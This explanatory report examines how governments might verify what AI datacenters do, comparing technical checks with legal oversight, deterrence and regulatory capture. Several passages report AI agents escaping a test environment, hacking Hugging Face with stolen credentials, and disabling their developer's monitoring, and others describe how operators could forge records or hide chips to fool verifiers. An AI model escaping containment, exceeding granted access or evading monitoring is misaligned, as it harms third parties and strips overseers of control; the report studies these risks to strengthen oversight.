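# Verifying what AI datacenters do when legal oversight of their operators may not be enough

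## What it means to verify how an AI datacenter is used

An AI datacenter is a building or group of neighbouring buildings that houses specialised computers for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments learn what happens inside mostly from the companies involved. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that the rules the EU, the United States and China had adopted by mid-2025 required developers to document and report on their own systems. The news agency AP reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Verifying how a datacenter is used means confirming what companies report with evidence beyond their word.

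A datacenter's operator is the company that runs it, and the verifier is the party that checks on it, which may be a regulator, another state or an appointed body. Regulators commonly start from a presumption of compliance, treating an operator as following the rules until there is evidence that it is not. Most of the technical literature instead assumes an untrusted datacenter, whose operator is willing and able to file false reports. For this case, researchers have proposed technical verification, which relies on measurement, cryptography or repeating the computation rather than on the operator's word. It is disputed whether a government needs these methods for companies within its borders or can continue to rely on the law to keep reports honest.

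A recent announcement by the AI developer Anthropic shows why verification is difficult. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. It accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had disclosed a similar delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk makes the claim more credible, but the law gives outsiders no way to check it by inspecting the chips.

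### The building and the companies behind it

The machines that matter are AI chips, which are either graphics processors (GPUs), mostly from NVIDIA, or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. Engineers pack them close together in cabinets called racks so that they can exchange data quickly. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, one standard NVIDIA rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary datacenter. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid carries it away through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building, visible from satellites, release it. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts and has the computing power of almost 1.5 million H100s, the NVIDIA chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit of computing power.

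The operator of an AI datacenter may not be the company whose models run there. Oracle owns the hardware that OpenAI uses at Stargate Abilene in Texas, and Amazon owns the hardware that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle. OpenAI and Anthropic are model developers, which design and train the models, and at these sites they are also cloud customers, which rent the computers. Meta fills every role itself at its Prometheus site. An operator can count its chips and read its power meters without knowing what a customer's program does, so a verifier may need records from both the operator and the customer. Outsiders often cannot tell who is using a site.

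The chips in an AI datacenter do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns from text, and in reinforcement learning, it learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data put the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. The article also cites an estimate that inference takes 44% of OpenAI's computing power.

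The same chips can run training or inference, so the hardware alone does not show that a datacenter is used for training. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of a training run generating attempts to be graded, and generating them is inference.

### Why compute is the proposed point of control

Compute is the processing power that goes into training and running models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave what has become the standard argument for regulating AI through it. The other technical ingredients, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hard to keep from anyone. Chips are physical objects, and four properties follow or come along with that:

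- Compute is detectable, because large-scale work needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power.
- It is excludable: a supplier can deny someone access to a chip far more easily than to a file.
- It is quantifiable, since the number of chips, their speed and the hours available set a ceiling on the work they can have done.
- Few firms supply it. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone makes the lithography machines that the most advanced ones require, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, record.

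The concentration of supply looks the most robust of these. Detectability is less consistent. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it has traced 15.7 million of the chips to an owner. Compute is simple to quantify if the operator is honest. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) objects to relying on the most readily available measurements, such as utilisation counters and on-chip clocks, because they come from chips that the operator controls.

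Compute has also become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, AP reported. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. This makes it harder to choose the compute threshold at which a rule should apply, but it matters much less to a verifier who only wants to know what a set of chips did.

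### Rules that a verifier might check

Proposed rules differ a good deal in what they would oblige a verifier to find out.

| Rule | What the verifier has to establish |
|---|---|
| Report every training run above a set number of operations | How much computation each run used, and that no run is missing |
| Run only models that a regulator has approved | Which model produced each output |
| Use a site for inference only | That no job changed a model's parameters |
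| Stop training a model that poses unmanageable risks | That no later version of the model exists |
| Keep a new model out of work on its successor for 60 to 90 days | What purpose the model's outputs served |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a rule can be checked if it can be stated in terms of measurable properties of models, data and code. The rules in the first four rows meet this test, at least in principle. The last rule, which Amodei proposed to Congress, fits the test badly because it depends on purpose, which is hard to measure. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself that exempts safety, alignment and security research, and Tech Trenches observes that the company decides which work counts.

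Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made an early proposal for checking rules like these through the hardware by monitoring training runs: firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters, developers would keep a transcript of the run that led to it, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could amass uncounted ones. Shavit's reason was that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The proposal did not cover inference. It also assumed a "covert adversary", who breaks a rule only where it can still appear compliant, which describes a large company that could lose its licence fairly well.

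### Four checks

Baker and colleagues extended the approach to inference and worked out what a complete verification regime would have to establish. They wrote mainly about agreements between states, but they say the same logic applies when a government body verifies what a private institution in its own country does.

Their scheme begins with declarations. Companies that own or use large numbers of AI chips report what they own and what they run. Whatever they have reported is declared use, and anything else is undeclared. The verifier then has four things to check:

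1. Accuracy: the declared work is what the operator reports it to be.
2. Compliance: that work meets the rule.
3. Accounting: known sites do nothing else.
4. Hidden sites: there are no others.

If all four hold, no violation is possible, because every use of the chips is declared and permitted. The accounting check, called compute accounting, tests whether the reported jobs add up to all the computation the chips could have done.

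A violator will pick whichever check is easiest to beat, so the chance of catching one is roughly the weakest check's chance of detection. If a regime would expose a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden site only 20% of the time, it would catch a careful violator about 20% of the time. Small violations spread over several checks could also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check below the overall threshold, for example at half of it. The scheme covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and deliberately excludes small models trained on a few dozen chips.

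Research has covered the four tasks unevenly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) uses the same division but addresses only accuracy and accounting. Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight proposals for international agreements focus more on sites already under control than on finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden sites to be the first task to become infeasible as dangerous work requires fewer chips.

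### Six layers

For carrying out the checks, Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four:

- On-chip security features would have the AI chips record what they run and vouch for the record with signed statements (attestation), in some versions from within a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to read or change.
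- Network taps are separate devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing through the cables between chips, for comparison with the declared work.
- Analog sensors measure side channels, the unintended paths such as power draw or radio emission by which information leaves a machine, while computers that the verifier trusts run samples of the declared work again (recomputation).
- Whistleblower programmes give employees a protected way to report violations, and perhaps a reward.
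- Interviews let the verifier question staff and look for inconsistencies.
- National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the operator's cooperation.

Having several layers provides redundancy, since an operator who defeats the sensors could still be reported by its staff. But Baker and colleagues judge that the layers that depend on equipment will probably remain open to circumvention until there is substantial further research. The layers that depend on people could start soon. Their effectiveness would depend on how many accomplices a violation needs. Developers publicly credited 287 people for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, but automation may shrink such teams. Intelligence work is the layer that transfers least well from treaties to domestic oversight, where a government would more naturally use ordinary investigators.

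Secrecy constrains verification because companies fear handing their methods to competitors. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) compares the problem to arms control, where the inspected party has legitimate secrets but may also be hiding violations. A verifier therefore needs ways to test records without taking them away.

### One operator, one rule

Suppose a fictional operator, Northfield Compute, has 20,000 H100 chips at one declared site and rents them to a model developer. Its licence permits only inference on any chips it owns. Over a 30-day month, the chips at the site can provide up to 20,000 × 720 = 14.4 million chip-hours. Northfield declares that it used 11 million of these, or about 76%, to serve one model to the developer's users, and that the other 3.4 million were idle time and maintenance. According to Epoch AI, average power consumption at AI datacenters is typically 60 to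 80% of capacity, so the declaration does not look unusual.

Northfield files commitments along with the declaration. These are short cryptographic fingerprints (hashes) of the model and of its logs of questions and answers. A commitment reveals nothing about the contents but commits Northfield to them, so it cannot substitute a different log later.

To check the log's accuracy, the regulator picks logged answers at random and has trusted machines recompute them with the committed model. If Northfield had been training something else and had made up the log as cover, the recomputed answers would probably not match the logged ones. But Baker and colleagues warn that an operator may be able to fake records that pass a partial rerun, and they call for further tests against such forgeries.

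Compliance is a separate matter, because an honest declaration can still describe a breach. Northfield might list a job that adjusted the model to a customer's data and hope nobody noticed that this changes the model's parameters and so counts as training. The adjusted model's fingerprint would differ from the one on file, which would reveal the breach.

The regulator also cannot accept the 3.4 million idle hours without checking them. The GPT-4 training run works out at 54 to 60 million hours on an older chip, the A100. An H100 is about three times as good, by an estimate that Transformer quotes, which brings the run down to 18 to 20 million hours. Northfield's declared idle time would cover that in under six months. GPT-4 is old by now, but the calculation shows that hours declared idle could hide a large training run. Northfield could also overstate the time it spends on serving, by claiming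 11 million hours for work that needs only 9 million. So the regulator has to compare power readings with the claimed idle time, and work out independently how long the declared serving should have taken.

None of these measurements would reveal another 5,000 chips in a warehouse that Northfield leases under a different name. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. To find the hidden chips, the regulator would have to compare the chips manufacturers sold with those it can count, or hear from someone who helped install them. If the licence had covered only the declared site, this last check would only require searching that site for undeclared chips.

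## The case for relying on law and presuming that operators comply

Northfield's regulator could get much of what it needs by demanding it. On its own soil, a government can refuse a company a licence, order it to hand over documents, question its staff under oath, search its buildings with a warrant, fine it and prosecute its managers. No state has these powers over a rival's datacenters. Those who would rely on law conclude that a government can presume its own companies comply and need not watch every machine, much as a tax office accepts most returns and audits a few.

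Some advocates of technical verification accept part of this. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) proposed fitting AI chips with a processor that checks how they are used, inside a casing that shows any attempt to open it. They had international agreements in mind, where there may be no one all parties trust to inspect their AI work so closely. They write that under domestic regulation, trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could do the checking. However, they make this concession in a single sentence, and they still list domestic oversight among the situations to consider when deciding how secure the device must be.

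*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) suggests that hardware checks might instead arrive at the national level first. But it also gives a reason for a government to prefer asking for records. In 2016 the FBI insisted that Apple help it unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone, then found another way in before a court had heard the dispute, so American courts never settled whether the government can force a company to open up its devices like this. The power to subpoena documents is much older and better established.

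### From the duty to report to the penalty

Legal oversight depends on a series of steps. The company has to report and keep records that someone can check the report against. If the report is false, an insider or investigator has to find out, and a court or regulator has to impose a penalty. Three recent laws provide for some of these steps for the largest AI developers: California's *SB 53* (2025); New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the final text from the New York State Senate; and the EU's AI Act (2024).

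| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with over 10^26 operations | Trained with over 10^26 operations | General-purpose models, with the strictest duties above 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
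| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Penalties possible from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

The duty to report falls on developers. California requires those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They also have to issue a report with each new frontier model and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. New York copied most of these requirements. The EU AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes the threshold of 10^25 training operations, and requires them to document how much computation the training used and how long it took.

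That documentation is the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring a declaration of compute use. It covers one model at a time and relies on the developer's word, so it cannot show that the same chips did no other training. A company that only rents out machines, as Northfield says it does, has nothing to report under either American statute.

Much also falls below the legal thresholds. By Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would fall outside the American definitions of a frontier model. In the best-known AI incident of the year, in July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California held that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

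The wording of the law makes that unsurprising. California defines a critical safety incident mostly by its results: death, bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring also counts as an incident, but only if it happens outside tests designed to elicit that behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

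Defenders of the legal approach can answer that legislatures can change definitions. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, and the statute directs it towards definitions that parties other than the developer can verify. OpenAI itself has asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

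Records get much less attention. The only retention rule in either American statute requires a developer to keep, for five years, any passages it blacks out of a published document. Neither statute requires anyone to log which jobs ran on which chips. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*), but such a demand can preserve only records that still exist.

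SB 53 does more for insiders. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections. This leaves a gap at datacenters, where contractors may install and maintain the machines. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's final act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

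The OpenAI case most easily shows how well the later links hold. The company disclosed the attack on 21 July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Bonta, California's Attorney General, opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena later that month and sued on 16 November.

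Under investigation, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California said this was more than the company had made public or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But the state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times.

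In discovery, each side of the lawsuit has to give the other its evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened, though a settlement before trial could cut discovery short. A judge could also order OpenAI to monitor its agents better.

The lawsuit came 118 days after the disclosure, which is quick for a case of this kind. But GPT-4's training reportedly took 90 to 100 days, so a forbidden training run of that length could start and finish while investigators were still preparing their case.

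The suit's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on law much older than SB 53. California is seeking court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled yet. The penalties written for frontier AI have had little chance to work, since the RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026) and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months.

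The maximum penalties are also smaller than their drafters intended. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and New York cut its two maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 on grounds that depend less on fines. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. The evidence can then inform better laws. This is a sensible way to begin under uncertainty, though verification is limited so far. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports to review but has no power to enter a datacenter or test a model.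 Illinois went further in 2026 with the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

### The presumption of conformity

EU law has a formal mechanism that resembles a presumption of compliance. European standards bodies write technical standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal, which makes them "harmonised". Under Article 40 of the AI Act, whoever meets a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Articles 53 and 55 apply this to developers of general-purpose models. A company that follows the standard does not have to argue separately that its methods satisfy the law, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

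Under the Act, developers are presumed to comply if they follow a harmonised standard, but not if they follow only a code of practice. The Commission published a code for general-purpose models in July 2025, and developers may use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A developer that follows neither has to show the Commission some other adequate means of complying.

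The presumption settles whether the standard is good enough, but not whether the company follows it. Suppose a standard specified how to count the operations in a training run. A developer that left half its chips out of the count would not be entitled to the presumption, but its filing could look exactly like that of a developer that counted all its chips and was entitled to it.

California and New York have a narrower equivalent. Each state may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is about as strict as its own or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then counts as complying with the state's reporting duty as long as it follows that rule, and breaks state law if it doesn't. This too spares companies duplicate paperwork without showing the state whether an incident went unreported.

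### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Someone other than the developer therefore has to be able to notice a false filing. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose giving that job to the companies that provide the computing power. Governments already use private firms this way. Banks verify their customers' identities and act to stop illicit payments, and airlines keep passenger records and deny boarding to people who break certain rules. The proposal was written for domestic regulation, so it applies directly to a government overseeing its own companies.

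In the scheme, providers protect models from theft, record who used how much compute, check what customers do against what they reported, and cut off customers that break the rules. Suppose developers have to report any training run above a set number of operations. A developer tells its provider that it is training several small models and no large one. The provider compares this with the use it can see and passes any mismatch to the regulator, which investigates. The provider could also withhold the chips for a large run until the developer proves it has notified the government.

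Heim and colleagues suggest that spot checks may be enough for less risky work, while riskier work might call for continuous monitoring. Providers would need common reporting formats, because a developer could otherwise hide a large run by splitting it among several providers.

Providers already have much of the necessary information because they collect it for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably tell large-scale pretraining from inference, and could estimate the operations a job used, without reading the customer's code. Providers could not check what data went into a model or whether a safety test had run. They could easily close a customer's account, but blocking one particular model would require looking at the customer's code or data. Of these judgements, the one about telling training from inference has held up least well, because it was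 made in 2024 about pretraining, and reinforcement learning is harder to tell from inference.

A bigger problem is that the provider may not be independent of the developer. Several leading developers own their datacenters or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues insist that a developer should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. That settles who has the duty, but it doesn't provide an independent party to report. At Prometheus, Meta would be reporting on itself. Even where the companies are separate, as at Stargate Abilene, a provider may be reluctant to report a customer that fills an entire site. Northfield's licence binds Northfield itself, so the intermediary would be the company under suspicion.

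The proposal has also lost its legal starting point in the United States. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend such record keeping to domestic customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### When cheating does not pay

The law does not have to catch every violation in order to work. A company that weighs costs against benefits will comply if it expects to lose more by cheating than it gains, an idea that the economist Gary Becker formalised in 1968. Let p be the chance that a violation ends in a penalty, F the amount the company then pays, and G its gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay when

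p × F > G

The chance p is the probability that the authorities detect the violation multiplied by the probability that they then prove it. If they detect 30% of violations and win 70% of the resulting cases, p is 21%.

Both the United States and Germany penalised Volkswagen for its diesel fraud. For about six years, until 2015, the company sold cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. The US Department of Justice announced $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in January 2017, and German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion (then about $1.18 billion) in June 2018. Suppose an AI developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion would gain $1 billion by hiding a training run.

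| If the developer, once caught, pays | Amount | p has to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's maximum for one violation | $1 million | Impossible |
| The RAISE Act's maximum for one later violation | $3 million | Impossible |
| Volkswagen's German fine | $1.18 billion | 85% |
| The EU AI Act's maximum, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 67% |
| Volkswagen's American penalties | $4.3 billion | 23% |

One hidden run might break several provisions of SB 53, for example if the developer also lied about it. But even if the state were certain to catch the developer, the fines would outweigh the gain only after more than a thousand violations, each fined at the maximum rate.

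Only €5 million of the German fine was punishment. The other €995 million took back the economic benefit Volkswagen gained from the offence. Taking back the gain leaves a company that is caught roughly where it started, so it deters cheating only if the authorities catch nearly everyone. On the German figures, the chance of being caught would have had to exceed 99.5%. The surrender of profits that California seeks from OpenAI has the same weakness if no other penalty is added.

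Deterrence then depends on p, and self-reporting gives little reason to think p is high. AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Those incidents had victims who could raise the alarm, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, but a hidden training run may not affect anyone outside the company. Volkswagen's cars passed official tests for years before researchers at West Virginia University measured their exhaust on the road. If p were 5%, the penalty for a $1 billion gain would have to exceed $20 billion to deter it.

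Defenders reply that fines are only part of what a company stands to lose. Including buybacks and compensation, the fraud cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. If getting caught costs that much, a $1 billion gain does not justify even a 4% chance of it. Damage to a company's reputation can cost even more. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall in its share price costs its owners $10 billion. Managers also risk prison. An American court sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, to seven years, and executives who wilfully certify false financial reports to American investors face up to 20. The penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on the developer, so personal liability has to come from general laws like these.

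All of this raises F without changing p, and managers who think discovery very unlikely may discount even a ruinous penalty, as some at Volkswagen evidently did. Insiders who talk raise p. Suppose that each person who knows of a hidden run has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, and that a report always leads to a penalty. If n people know, then p is 1 − 0.99^n. If 287 people knew, the number OpenAI credited for GPT-4, p would be 94%, which is enough to deter in every row of the table where deterrence is possible at all.

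The 1% is a guess, and it is generous to assume that colleagues act independently, since they may own stock in the company and influence one another. NPR reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The value of p also depends heavily on how many people know the secret. With 50 people it falls to about 40%, and with 20 it is 18%, which is too low for even the American penalties to deter.

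## The case that regulators may lose their hold over operators

The deterrence calculation assumes that once a violation is discovered, someone has the power and the will to punish the company. Many who favour technical verification doubt that this will last. They fear that AI companies will become so rich, opaque and hard to do without that governments can no longer enforce rules against them.

That fear combines at least six kinds of weakness. Some are already visible, while others are mostly forecasts.

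| How oversight could weaken | Observed by December 2026 | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators see only what companies report | State laws provide no independent check on internal use | Companies keep their best models in-house for good |
| Regulators lack staff and speed | Reports come quarterly, while models change continuously | The gap widens as AI speeds up research |
| Governments depend on the companies | AI investment props up California's budget | Dependence stops a government from enforcing |
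| Companies gain money and influence | Heavy campaign spending; one state law replaced | Companies can reliably block regulation |
| Sites are abroad or foreign-run | American companies run much of the world's capacity outside the US | Companies move to escape rules |
| The operator's AI outclasses the regulator's | AI agents have disabled their own developer's monitoring | An operator uses such agents against a regulator |

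Nearly all the evidence concerns model developers. It also applies when the developer operates the datacenter, as Meta does at Prometheus, but it is less certain to apply to a company like Northfield that only rents out machines.

### What regulators can see

When a developer uses a model only inside the company, outsiders can't learn about it from user complaints, researchers' tests or competitors' studies, as they can with a publicly released model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the EU AI Act, the California and New York statutes and a proposed federal law treat such internal use. Both state laws cover it, but neither defines "extensively", a word on which the duty depends. Both require summaries of risk rather than the underlying test data, and neither provides an independent way to verify the summaries.

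The federal bill would let officials demand code, data and models, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because officials need information to oversee a company but could compel it only through oversight. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

Kwon and Casper analysed legal texts, so their findings concern what a regulator can demand, not how much companies have hidden. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that developers already use models internally, sometimes for a long time before release. It also predicts that developers may have strong reasons never to release their most advanced models.

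The company did not know what was happening during the Hugging Face break-in. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the platform for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK reported that about 700 agents took part. The Associated Press reported that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers.

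California alleges that OpenAI tests models without the safeguards its public models have, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. These allegations are unproven, but OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

This failure differs from the one that most work on untrusted datacenters assumes. A regulator relying on OpenAI's reports would have learned nothing during the attack, even if every report had been honest. The threat of punishment does little to prevent this except give the company a reason to watch its machines more closely.

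### Speed and staff

Developers can change an internal model continuously because no customers need a stable version. Quarterly summaries and a yearly review of the company's safety framework can miss these changes, and Kwon and Casper point out that neither state law specifies which changes require an interim update. The shorter deadlines for reporting incidents help only after someone has noticed an incident.

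Staffing is harder to determine. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight of Bonta's lawyers, but that is little evidence of how many people in his office could read a training log. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a more general argument about regulatory capture, the tendency of regulation to drift towards the preferences of the industry it covers. Capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators and a few companies hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions, so there is a risk of capture, but this does not show that it has happened.

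States partly make up for small offices by acting together. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbots when California brought its case. *AI Reporter* (2026), a digest from the law firm Benesch, describes state attorneys general as the main enforcers of AI rules.

### Dependence

California would be the obvious place for financial dependence on AI companies to stop regulators from enforcing the law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. In budget projections, the money helps turn a deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

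Bonta sued OpenAI anyway. This is only one case, but few governments had more to lose. Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so Bonta does not have to balance the state's budget. Dependence probably restrains a government more where the same officials balance the budget and decide whether to sue.

Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, examine dependence as part of a wider account of power between states and AI companies. They sort what each side does by whether it strengthens or weakens the other, and give a case for each combination:

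- Meta's platforms weakened states by giving foreign actors a means to interfere in elections.
- The EU weakened companies through its digital and AI laws.
- The Chinese developer DeepSeek strengthened its government by following censorship rules and supplying technology for surveillance.
- The Trump administration strengthened American companies by removing rules and backing the Stargate datacenters.

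Singh and Reuel think companies could deter strict oversight merely by threatening to leave Singapore, where technology made up 17.7% of the economy in 2024. But they also list electricity, chips and permission to build as things that AI companies need and a government can cut off or ration. A government can easily find a datacenter that draws hundreds of megawatts.

Singh and Reuel do not establish which side is gaining. They have no quantitative measure of power, and they acknowledge that an apparent loss of state power may only be a delay while governments adapt.

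### Money and political will

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it sold about $81 billion of shares and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Fines of a few million dollars hardly matter to a company that size. But wealth alone is weak evidence of a hold over government, and a listed company has to publish audited accounts and answer to securities regulators and to shareholders who can sue.

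Campaign spending is more direct evidence. Leading the Future, a group that favours light regulation, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The rival group Public First Action, which wants stricter rules, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

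NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future, the industry group, won, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Leading the Future's higher win rate partly reflects the safe seats many of its candidates held. Its largest setback came in South Carolina, where it spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in a state that usually votes heavily Republican. Its most prominent success came in a New York primary in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law. Public First had spent $15 million supporting him.

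In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need "to plant new forests" for the paper.

The industry's money failed to win the election, but it helped unseat one legislator who had regulated the industry. Anthropic, itself a regulated company, helped fund the victories for regulation. It may sincerely want stricter rules, but a legislator who owes a seat to its money is not obviously better placed to police the company.

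Colorado offers the clearest example of a state weakening its AI law. Its 2024 AI Act covered matters such as bias testing rather than datacenters. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both challenged the act in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the state replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter law based on disclosure, before any court had ruled. Benesch attributes the change to industry pressure as well as the legal challenges.

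Some of that pressure came from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president cannot override state law by decree. Congress has not passed a law that does so. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main ways states learn what developers are doing. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

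*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that states competing with each other for power have reason to remove obstacles for their companies. A government that does so still has power over those companies, but while the policy lasts, oversight may be as weak as if it had lost that power.

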